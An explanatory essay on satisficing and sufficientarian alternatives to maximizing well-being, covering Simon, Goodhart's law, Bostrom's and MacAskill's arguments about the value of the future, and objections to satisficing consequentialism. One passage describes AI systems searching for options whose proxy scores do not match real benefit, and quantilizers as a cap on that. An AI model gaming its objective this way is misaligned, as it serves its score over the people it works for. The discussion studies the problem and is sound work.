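# Satisficing and sufficientarian beneficence as alternatives to maximizing well-being

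## What it means to help enough instead of as much as possible

Beneficence is acting for the good of others. Anyone who practises it, whether a neighbour, a charity or a government, must decide how much good to aim for. They can try to do as much as possible, or they can try to do enough, which means bringing people up to some acceptable level or doing a reasonable share of the work, and then stopping or slowing down.

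Suppose a woman brings her elderly neighbour, who is home after a hip operation, a hot meal three evenings a week and stays for half an hour. The neighbour eats properly, has some company and is recovering. The woman could come every evening, drive the neighbour to the sea on Sundays, or spend her holiday money on a better physiotherapist, and any of these would improve the neighbour's life further. People disagree about whether she ought to do more, and why.

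### Well-being, and two ways of aiming at it

The woman wants to improve her neighbour's well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that it is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, whether or not one then feels satisfied. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitude to them.

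How much help is enough depends partly on what well-being consists of. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist would all approve of the hot meals. But if the neighbour likes her television and has no wish to join the lunch club down the road, the objective list theorist may see some reason to coax her into going, while the other two may see little.

Maximizing means choosing the option with the greatest expected value on some measure. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a trip to the sea has an even chance of making the neighbour's week 8 points better or of tiring her out and making it 2 points worse, its expected value is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. A maximizer therefore prefers it to an ordinary visit worth a certain 2. Standard utilitarians apply this rule to everyone's combined well-being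 and recognize no other moral requirement.

The rule to maximize well-being presupposes that a best option exists. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker considers a genie who offers a person any level of well-being she names. There is no upper limit, so she could always have named more. Many philosophers think she may rationally pick some very high level, though at least one has argued that any choice she makes is irrational. Ordinary benefactors don't face this problem because their money and time are limited.

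Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes two senses of "good enough". An outcome can be good enough in the absolute sense, because it lies above some fixed threshold, or in the comparative sense, because it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. For example, a woman might be able to help a neighbour whose well-being is at 30 on a scale of 100, where the absolute threshold is 60. If she can raise the neighbour to 45 at most, none of her options is good enough in the absolute sense, but raising the neighbour to 43 is good enough in the comparative sense. If she can instead raise the neighbour to either 62 or 90, then 62 is good enough in the absolute sense but falls far short in the comparative sense.

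A sufficiency threshold is the level of well-being or resources that counts as enough for a person. It differs from the satisficer's standard, which is used to judge whether a choice is good enough. Someone might think that helping a neighbour three evenings a week is a decent contribution while believing that the neighbour still has much less than enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the threshold central to distribution with his doctrine of sufficiency, the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough.

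### Where "satisficing" came from

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. He was criticizing the "economic man" of the textbooks, not writing about beneficence. Economic man knows his options, can work out what would follow from each, and can rank all the results on one scale. Simon saw no evidence that people facing decisions of any complexity make, or can make, these calculations.

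In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon replaced the maximizer with a simpler chooser. One example is a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Any offer of at least that much is satisfactory and has a value of 1, while any lower offer has a value of 0. If offers arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, he takes the first that meets his price. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

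Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both offers were very satisfactory. Part of his answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, and so has to compare $16,000 in hand with later offers he can't foresee. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best price to hold out for on any day equals the average price the seller could expect if he let that day pass and set his prices optimally from then on. Computing that price requires almost complete information about the probabilities of later offers. A seller without that information can start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers he receives until he accepts one.

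Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions in chess, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

He also allowed for goods that have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set an acceptable level for each and take a job that meets them all. A benefactor can do the same with pain, company and food, without deciding how much company would make up for a given amount of pain.

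Simon used the verb "satisfice" in a 1956 paper. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), later explained that a person forms an aspiration about how good an option he should find, and stops searching when he finds one that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. This makes sense for a search rule, because it keeps a seller from waiting forever. It would look odd in an account of what people in need have a claim to, since a neighbour's claim to a hot meal does not obviously shrink because volunteers are hard to find.

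### A cheap way to decide, and a permission to do less

Simon's seller accepts a good enough offer because he lacks information. The argument does not imply that he may choose the worse of two offers he already has. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, calls this use of satisficing a "stopping rule": someone looking for a wine to serve with dinner stops when she finds a suitable one.

A maximizer who counts the cost of searching can end up doing the same thing as a satisficer. *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) says the optimizer stops when the cost of further search exceeds the probability of finding a better option times the gain from finding it. Suppose the seller holds an offer of $16,000, sees a one-in-ten chance that another month will bring him $3,000 more, and would pay $500 to keep the house that long. The expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × $3,000 = $300, which is less than the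 $500 cost, so the optimizer sells. A satisficer with an aspiration of $15,000 sells on the same day because the offer is good enough. He needs to know only his own aspiration level, whereas the optimizer needs estimates of the odds, the gain and the cost.

Economists have often concluded that people with limited time and knowledge still maximize within their constraints. Simon disagreed, arguing that people generally do not know what further search would require or yield, so they need a simpler rule. He later wrote of human beings who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. On either view, people accept less than the best because they lack wits, time or information.

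Some moral philosophers who adopted the term "satisficing" mean something stronger by it. Michael Slote argued that a person can rationally choose an option that she herself judges inferior, and he presented a satisficing form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Byron illustrates the claim about rationality with a man who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz. The man already knows that he currently prefers the Zinfandel, so he has no search to cut short. On Slote's view, he may still open the Shiraz because it is satisfactory.

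Tucker isolates the disputed claim by stipulating a "transparent situation", in which the agent knows exactly what her options are and how they rank, so ignorance can't excuse her choice. He also sets aside "motivated submaximizers", who take less than the best for the sake of something else they care about, such as a promise or a family tie. He thinks almost all published defences of satisficing really defend such people.

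The woman with the soup could fit any of these descriptions. If she doesn't know which of forty possible kindnesses would help most and picks the first that will do, she is satisficing in Simon's sense. If she knows that the Sunday trip would do more good but has promised Sunday to her son, she has a competing reason, and few people would object. But she might know that the trip would do more good, have no competing reason, and still stay home because she aims only to help enough and three evenings of soup are enough. Simon's arguments about limited knowledge don't address whether that is morally permissible.

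### Three things a cap can limit

A cap, as used here, is any rule that limits beneficent effort. Some caps limit what the benefactor must do, so that a person who gives away a tenth of her income has done her part, however much good another pound would do. Others limit what recipients have a claim to, so that nobody owes more to a neighbour who is well fed, mobile and not lonely. A cap can also limit optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process shifts outcomes towards high scores on its objective.

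A view can include one of these caps and reject the rest. Someone may hold that nobody has a claim to more than enough and still face a duty with no limit in practice, because so many people have less than enough. The woman who gives a tenth may accept only a limit on what morality can require of her, and think that every improvement in a life matters, however well that life is already going. A health ministry may accept that it ought to do all the good it can, and that patients have a claim to the best care it can provide, but still refuse to have its hospitals maximize a single score because it does not trust the score.

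An argument for one kind of cap may therefore not support another. For example, the ministry's distrust of its score does not give the donor a reason to stop giving at a tenth.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The ministry's score is open to doubt because nobody can observe well-being directly. Benefactors use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. Psychologists ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Health economists count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's state of health. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes these as rough measures of health that people often use as indicators of welfare.

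Simon came across the same habit twenty years before he wrote about satisficing. In 1934–35 he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the purpose of the recreation programme, but they quarrelled continually over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other. Simon recalled in his lecture that they could not do this because no one could measure what either activity contributed. Each official instead judged spending by a subordinate goal that he could connect with action. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played together with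 adult guidance. Simon added that nothing uniquely determines which subordinate goals people adopt, and that self-interest can influence the choice.

A proxy may work well for years, then lose its link with the real goal once people or machines start to optimize it. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a home-care service asks its clients to rate each visit from 1 to 5. The figures below are invented.

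| What the helper does | Client's rating (1–5) | Real benefit (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried visit | 3.1 | 3 |
| Unhurried visit, with the prescribed walking exercises | 4.2 | 8 |
| Unhurried visit, skipping the exercises because they hurt | 4.6 | 5 |
| Sweets, flattery and a request for a 5 at the door | 4.9 | 2 |

As long as helpers vary only how long they take over the full visit, ratings and benefit rise together, and a manager can use the ratings to judge how much clients benefit. Then she starts paying a bonus for the highest rating. Helpers discover that the exercises lower their ratings and, later, that sweets raise them, and the clients end up walking less well than before.

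If the manager had asked only for a rating of 4 or more, a helper who did the exercises would already have met the target and would have had no reason to experiment. But the sweets would have met it too. A target like this gives helpers less reason to look for bad options, but it doesn't rule those options out.

Designers of AI systems face a worse version of the manager's problem. They do not know how to write well-being into a program's objective, so they use a score instead. A program can also search through far more options than a home helper would think of, which makes it more likely to find options whose scores don't match their benefits. A cap on optimization appeals to these designers because it might offer some protection while the score is still an imperfect proxy. One proposed design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of actions instead of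 always taking the highest-scoring one.

Machine-learning engineers use a version of Simon's rule for a different reason. When they have several metrics and no sound way to combine them, they optimize one and set aspiration levels for the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, they might make a classifier as accurate as possible while keeping false positives, coverage and running time at acceptable levels. Accuracy has no cap, so Goodhart's law still applies to it.

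## The case for maximizing: what is lost by stopping at enough

Suppose the neighbour recovers from her hip operation. She eats well, walks to the shops and sees her friends, and by any ordinary standard she has enough. The woman who used to bring her meals has a ticket for a concert that evening but can't go, and nobody else she knows wants it. She can put the ticket through the neighbour's letterbox or throw it away.

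Most people would find it odd to throw the ticket away, and a maximizer can build a general argument from that reaction. The neighbour has enough, but the concert would still make her life better, and nobody would lose anything of comparable value if she got the ticket. The woman therefore needs a reason to withhold it, and "she already has enough" doesn't look like one. That fact would help explain who should get the ticket first if someone worse off also wanted it, but not why the woman should withhold it when nobody else does.

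The maximizer extends the argument to help that requires a sacrifice, as long as the sacrifice is smaller than the benefit. If the ticket cost £5, and the concert would do the neighbour much more good than £5 would do the woman, she should buy it. The same reasoning applies to later concerts and other neighbours, so the maximizer soon asks a great deal of her. Many philosophers think no one can be morally required to do this much, but they can still agree that the neighbour's life goes less well when the woman stops helping.

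A cap's opportunity cost is the difference between the best outcome it rules out and the outcome under the cap. This cost is easy to overlook because the neighbour never finds out about the concert, and a patient dying of a disease that researchers could have cured will probably blame the disease rather than the cap.

### How large the loss could be

Bostrom (2003) gave an extreme example of opportunity cost in *Astronomical Waste*, estimating how many lives humanity forgoes for each century it delays settling the stars around it. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. That allows 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. At about one life per century, each century of delay means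 forgoing 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, with 10¹⁰ around each star, Bostrom still estimated a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

These numbers matter morally only on certain assumptions. Bostrom assumed that the lives would be worth living, that a life doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that it doesn't count for less because it comes later. He thought the conclusion would still hold with the last two assumptions relaxed somewhat. The main argument also counts creating a happy person as a gain. The concert ticket case is different because the neighbour already exists and misses a concert if the woman throws the ticket away, whereas nobody misses out on living in the Virgo Supercluster if it is never settled.

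Even a maximizer who accepts all of this shouldn't conclude that humanity ought to hurry. Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If a settled civilization would last a billion years, then raising the chance that it ever exists by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of a billion. He therefore advised utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed. His maximizer objects to stopping for good, but will accept a very long pause if it makes a permanent failure less likely. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, notes that later writers often use it to mean the loss from such a failure, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

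A cap could also deprive people alive now of a great deal. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that advanced AI would bring rapid progress against disease and poverty. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* describes the essay's central idea as a hundred years of scientific progress in ten. If Amodei is right, a rule that kept such systems out of medicine for that decade would leave patients with ten years' worth of new treatments instead of a hundred.

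The forecast is conditional on AI systems that Amodei likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre. According to Haggstrom, Amodei expects them perhaps as soon as late 2026 and perhaps a few years later. The forecast's decade has barely begun, if at all, so events since 2024 can neither confirm nor refute it. Progress may also be slow at first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would quickly cut death rates, because many new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide.

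### Whether value levels off

Someone who defends stopping at enough may reply that the benefits above that line are too small to matter much. Money seems to work this way. In 2003 Bostrom himself remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. If well-being levels off as resources grow, a high cap deprives each person of little well-being.

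The maximizer can answer that if another pound does little for Gates, it should go to someone for whom it does more. Diminishing returns are a reason to stop only when nobody would still benefit much from more money. Money may also be a poor guide to other goods. Bostrom thought it far from clear that extra years of healthy life, or greater mental powers, would lose their value so quickly.

A civilization that settles for a merely good future could lose most of the value it could have achieved. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of that best future. Leaving the threats in place but making the surviving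 future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much.

MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, and the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving future would be 90% as good as the best, removing the threats would add 18%, while perfecting the future would add only 8%.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) defends the low figure. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and little animal suffering. This is about as generous a picture of enough as anyone could ask for, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may still fall far short of what is possible.

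One of their reasons is that a single flaw can destroy much of a future's value. They suggest that this value may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors then has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it scores 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the last, its value is 0.1. The people living in it might not notice the flaw. For example, they could fill the future with blissful machines, which a hedonist might welcome but an objective list theorist would consider an almost total waste. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum reply, objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative value, although humanity could easily create a future worse than nothing, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. That matters for caps because giving humanity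 more power to shape the future would then sometimes do harm.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other reason is that, on a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. They count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A common-sense utopia around one star would achieve far less.

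Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the better future and extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other. Someone who thinks the common-sense utopia has only a tenth of the value of the best future must therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the utopia. Someone with a linear view would give up the guarantee for a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future. They admit that this can seem fanatical and that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

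Moorhouse and MacAskill think the natural way to avoid the gamble, putting a ceiling on value, rarely helps. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, everything humanity could do covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve. That stretch is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how one adds up good and bad things.

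Suppose we total goods and bads separately and put a ceiling on each total. A civilization that has spread to every reachable star will be close to the ceiling for goods, but if even a tiny fraction of what it produces is bad, the bads could add up to a whole star system's worth and cancel much of the value. On this view, a benefactor loses little by limiting how much happiness she creates but may lose a great deal by limiting how much suffering she prevents.

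If one instead subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, many futures come out close to the best. But a million galaxies of misery would exactly cancel a million galaxies of joy. Adding one utopia around a single star would then raise the total from no better than extinction to nearly perfect, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that it is hard to write down a tidy theory on which enough is nearly as good as the best. But someone who has thought about the gamble and would still keep the common-sense utopia has a reason to doubt the linear view, just as the oddity of the two million galaxies is a reason to doubt the alternative. They also consider someone who divides her confidence equally between a linear view and two views with ceilings. If she averages the three, she values the common-sense utopia a little over half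 as much as the best future. They regard simple averaging as arbitrary, and the methods they prefer give the linear view more weight.

A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, and so warned against picturing futures that fall this far short as barren or hollow.

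### When the risk outweighs the loss

The concert ticket carried no risk, but the health ministry refuses to maximize a single score because it fears that patients would end up worse off. Judging such a cap requires comparing the benefits it rules out with the harms it might prevent.

Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year in a region of 10 million. Existing treatments keep most patients alive into their sixties. The government decides that this is enough and bans research on a cure that uses a modified virus. Under the ban, 500,000 people will die over the 25 years before a safer cure arrives. Without the ban, researchers will find the cure at once and save all of them, unless the virus escapes and kills everyone in the region, which has probability *p*. The expected number of deaths is 500,000 with the ban and *p* × 10 million without it. These are equal when *p* is 5%, so the ban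 increases expected deaths if the risk is lower and reduces them if it is higher.

Changing the example moves the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability of an escape |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Without an escape, the research finds a cure only half the time | 2.6% |
| An escape would kill 1 million people in total | 50% |
| An escape would also prevent 90 million later lives | 0.5% |

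The last row assumes that the disease itself doesn't reduce the number of later lives, because most patients have had their children before they die. The example also treats *p* as known, but in practice people have to guess it, and it may rise with optimization pressure. Some proofs about misspecified goals address that possibility.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom makes the same kind of comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability *x*, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so the break-even risk is about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years, the break-even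 risk is 33%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses a similar exercise to reach the more modest conclusion that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

Bostrom's 97% is far above the 5% in the invented region because the alternative to taking the risk is much worse in his case. The ban on research leaves nearly everyone in the region alive, so they would lose almost everything in an escape. In Bostrom's calculation, everyone dies within decades anyway, so a catastrophe takes 40 years of life from the average person, while success adds 1,360. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and notes that 170,000 people die every day.

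The calculation also assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that later years count for less. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much as 40, the break-even risk would be 50%, and if they were worth 1.1 times as much, it would be about 9%. Whether the gamble is worth taking can therefore depend on whether value levels off. Bostrom models a milder levelling-off, based on research in health economics, and finds that it lengthens the best delay without changing the general picture.

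Haggstrom, who has written about AI risk for years, called the paper a shock. He objects that it counts only people alive today and treats them as if they cared mainly about their own well-being, when many want the world to continue after them. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

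Bostrom says that he leaves future generations out. Counting them would change the verdict enormously, since he estimated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. He has not reversed himself, because the earlier paper already said that people who count only the living should care more about speed. A defender in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* described concern for existing people as one component of a more plausible, more complex view. That is reasonable, but it means that no one can treat the 97% figure as a final answer.

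Averaging creates a further difficulty. The same calculation would justify a plan certain to kill 96% of people today and give 1,400 years to each of the remaining 4%, because the average would be 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40. Most people would consider that plan monstrous, so they must care about something besides the average number of years.

### Waiting, and losses that nobody can undo

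The government in the invented region could delay the research for safety tests instead of banning it permanently or starting it today. Suppose the risk of an escape is 3% now, and five years of tests would reduce it to 1%.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Start now | 0.03 × 10 million = 300,000 |
| Wait five years, then start | 100,000 from the disease + 0.01 × 10 million = 200,000 |
| Never start | 500,000 |

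Waiting is better than starting now, and starting now is better than never starting. Each percentage point of risk leads to as many deaths as five years of the disease, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the tests reduce the risk by more than one point every five years. A maximizer would support this ban but want it lifted as soon as the tests fell below that rate.

Bostrom's models often favour waiting too. In one version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. For many settings he therefore recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could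 do more harm than good.

The case for waiting assumes that someone will be able to lift the cap. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of a longer paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. A limit that one generation adopts as a precaution might then bind all later ones. The full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026), argues that people who take a long view shouldn't care only about existential risk. It says that doing so would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless, but that a locked-in future could fall anywhere between. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that most forms of lock-in with predictable long-term effects might leave less than a tenth of the achievable value, and would then count as existential catastrophes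 themselves. Both sides would regard a permanent cap on the future as a very serious loss if the linear view is correct.

MacAskill thinks that we have almost no idea what the best possible future would look like, and that committing to a particular vision of it today would be a great mistake. He would rather reach a state in which existential risk is very low, many different moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions thoughtfully. He also denies that people must always maximize the good, whatever the sacrifice or the means.

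Losses from waiting can be just as permanent for the people who suffer them. The 100,000 people who die during the five years of tests will not benefit from the cure. But the region will still have a government that can notice its mistake and lift the ban, whereas nobody will be left to correct a mistake if the virus escapes.

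## Satisficing consequentialism: permission to do less than the best

If the woman must always do the most good she can, she acts wrongly whenever she goes to the cinema or buys a spare pair of shoes, because the money would do more good elsewhere. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to give to the desperately poor unless they would otherwise spend the money on something of comparable moral importance. Case (2016) notes in *Rethinking Demandingness* that even some philosophers who sympathize with Singer find this disturbing. The demandingness objection is the complaint that a moral theory asks too much of people.

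In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell discusses David Sobel's reply to the objection that maximizing is too demanding. Sobel argues that the poor lose far more if the rich keep their money than the rich lose by giving it, yet nobody complains that a milder morality is too demanding of the poor. Defenders of the objection answer that a milder morality doesn't require the poor to do anything, and that a demand can only be excessive for someone who has to act on it. Chappell thinks this explains the intuition but leaves open whether anyone should trust it. He puts more weight on the oddity of drawing the line between right and wrong just below the best act, so that a donor who gives £499 when she could have managed £500 has done something wrong.

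In a 1984 symposium paper, Michael Slote argued that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. He drew on cases in which people settle for less on their own behalf, such as a man who turns down a snack that would do him some good, or one who, like Simon's seller, accepts a good enough price for his house. But unlike the man who turns down the snack, a benefactor who settles for less gives up someone else's good.

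Satisficing consequentialism permits an act if the value of its outcome is at least some baseline *n*. If no available act reaches *n*, the agent must do the best she can. In Hurka's terms, the baseline can be absolute or comparative. Slote suggested that it might be a percentage, or some other mathematical function, of the achievable good.

### Choosing less for a reason, and for none

In *Satisficing Consequentialism*, Pettit (1984) replied to Slote in the same symposium. He accepted that some consequentialists may have good, though inconclusive, reasons to adopt satisficing as a policy. But he thought that satisficing without such a reason is irrational for anyone, consequentialist or not. He called this "unmotivated submaximization", which means knowingly taking the worse option when the better one is no more burdensome.

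Tucker finds that this charge depends on two premises. The first is that if an option is better, people have some reason to choose it. The second is that people who have a reason to choose an option may turn it down only if they have a competing reason. Tucker accepts the first and thinks critics have never properly defended the second.

Tucker argues that a reason can make a choice acceptable, and can also make refusing that choice unacceptable. For example, the pain of an operation makes it unacceptable for a person to go ahead without some excuse, such as that the operation will save her life. But some reasons might only make a choice acceptable. Tucker suggests that improvements to a life have both kinds of force until the person is flourishing, and after that only make a choice acceptable. On this view, someone may choose 9 million units of well-being over 9 million and one. The 9 million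 units give her an excellent reason for her choice, and that reason doesn't compete with her reason to take the larger amount, because the larger amount contains the same 9 million.

Tucker concludes only that the debate is a stalemate, with no good argument yet on either side. He also doesn't count Slote as an ally. Slote's moderate person still has a reason to take the best option but declines it because he doesn't need more, and Tucker classes that lack of need as a competing reason.

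Even if Tucker is right about the 9 million units, his point is hard to apply to beneficence, because he defines "good enough" by whether the agent herself is flourishing. A woman who declines one extra unit of her own well-being doesn't owe anyone a justification, but if the unit would have gone to her neighbour, she needs a reason to withhold it, as she did with the concert ticket.

### Bringing the outcome down to good enough

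Ben Bradley sharpened this complaint in 2006. Suppose that an outcome of 100 is good enough, and that the neighbour's son has booked a physiotherapist whose visits will bring the outcome to 120 if the woman does nothing. She rings the clinic and cancels, which reduces the outcome to 100. Satisficing consequentialism permits this because 100 still reaches the baseline. Bradley called this the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

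Bradley tested several definitions of "good enough" and rejected them all. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* lists the kinds Bradley considered, including definitions based on how close an outcome comes to the best one, how good it is for each individual, and what it means for the agent. The table applies rules of these kinds to invented numbers.

| Rule for what the agent may do | What the rule allows |
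|---|---|
| Any act with a total of at least 100 | Cutting the total from 120 to 100 |
| Any act with at least 80% of the best available total | Cutting the total from 120 to 96 |
| Any act that leaves each person with at least 50 | Cutting two neighbours from 60 each to 50 each |
| Any act with a total of at least 100, if every better act would cost the agent more | Cutting the total from 120 to 100 to save herself a penny |
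| The best act that costs the agent no more than £50,000 | Killing an uncle to inherit £60,000 |

Bradley took a rule like the last one from a conversation with the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Slater agrees with Bradley that the rule avoids gratuitous prevention but still fails because it permits plainly wrong acts of self-interest. The uncle's case is a counterexample because a consequentialist counts a lost inheritance as a sacrifice like any other, so sparing the uncle would require the heir to sacrifice more than the limit.

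Turri's *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily* sets out an example, already used by Tim Mulgan, in which satisficers seem to condone murder. A trolley with ten people aboard is heading for a cliff, and Mary stands on a bridge with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and a bystander called Bob. She has four options, none of which requires any sacrifice from her. If she throws the heavy sandbag, everyone lives. If she throws the light one, two passengers die. If she throws Bob, he and one passenger die. If she shoots Bob, his body stops the trolley and only he dies.

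Mulgan argues that a satisficer must sometimes accept less than the best. If the light sandbag is good enough, then Mary may also shoot Bob, because shooting him leads to one death instead of two. The satisficer could raise the baseline until only the heavy sandbag meets it, but a baseline that high in every case would be about as demanding as maximizing.

### Limiting the sacrifice instead of the good

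Turri responds by proposing a condition on what can count as good enough. If the agent could produce a better outcome without a significant personal sacrifice, the worse one doesn't qualify. Mary can throw the heavy sandbag without any such sacrifice, so nothing else she could do is good enough. Turri sees no interesting sense in which it is too demanding to ask someone to bring about a better outcome when doing so requires no sacrifice.

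Turri also considers a Mary with a weak spine, who would be paralysed if she threw the heavy sandbag. He thinks it unclear whether she must still throw it, and notes that his condition, being only a necessary one, doesn't imply that she may throw the light one. In fact, it implies that she may not. Among the options that cost her nothing, shooting Bob has the best outcome, with one death instead of two. Throwing the light sandbag is therefore not good enough, while shooting Bob meets the condition. Turri could say that killing a man is itself a grave personal sacrifice, but that would hardly explain why it is wrong.

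In 2010 Jason Rogers developed a fuller version in response to Bradley. As Chappell describes it, an agent may choose a worse outcome only when the better ones would require a comparatively large sacrifice from her. Chappell thinks the theory's aim is sound but that it is more complicated than it needs to be.

Chappell's own proposal in *Willpower Satisficing*, which he calls constrained maximizing, abandons the baseline for outcomes. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. The agent must do the most good she can within a limit on burdens, and if she chooses to exceed that limit, she must still do as much good as possible for the burden she takes on.

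Chappell measures burdens by willpower. Suppose the woman's limit is 5 units of effort.

| Option | Effort | Good done | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | No, because she could do 40 for an effort of 4 |
| Bring soup and leave at once | 4 | 25 | No, for the same reason |
| Bring soup and stay to talk | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| Visit every evening but skip the walking exercises | 8 | 60 | No, because she could do 72 for the same effort |
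| Visit every evening and do the exercises | 8 | 72 | Yes, and more than she has to do |

She may not cancel the physiotherapist, because leaving the booking alone takes no effort and does more good.

Chappell gives several reasons for measuring demands by effort instead of money or welfare. He compares two cases. In the first, a person who has never thought of giving away a large part of his savings must decide whether to do so. In the second, the person has set up the same transfer while sleepwalking, has got used to the idea in his dreams, and only has to refrain from cancelling it. The sum lost is the same, but Chappell thinks the first demand is greater because it is harder to meet. Exercise can also feel like a lot to ask of a lazy person, even when it is good for him on balance.

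He sets the limit at the effort a person would have to be willing to make, at a given moment, to show adequate concern for others. He leaves the question of how much concern is adequate to a theory of blame. A selfish man has a high limit because he needs a lot of willpower to treat people decently. If he becomes kinder and decency takes a quarter of the effort, his limit falls to a quarter of what it was. Someone who would enjoy spoiling other people's lives can't use the difficulty of restraint as an excuse, because his limit rises to cover the effort restraint takes.

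Chappell thinks the most serious objection concerns hobbies. A person training for a marathon could usually do more good with the same willpower, so the training looks impermissible. Chappell tentatively answers that giving up one marathon may be easy, but a lifelong policy of giving up every such project would be very hard. He accepts that anyone who could live that way without strain ought to.

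### How much good for how much effort

Slater objected in 2020 that Chappell's rule is too strict with people who do more than they must. Suppose a man doesn't have to take his mother out, but takes her to his favourite restaurant instead of hers. If the two trips are equally hard and going to hers would produce slightly more happiness, the rule implies that he has done wrong. A defender of the rule can reply that this is a very minor wrong, and Slater grants this.

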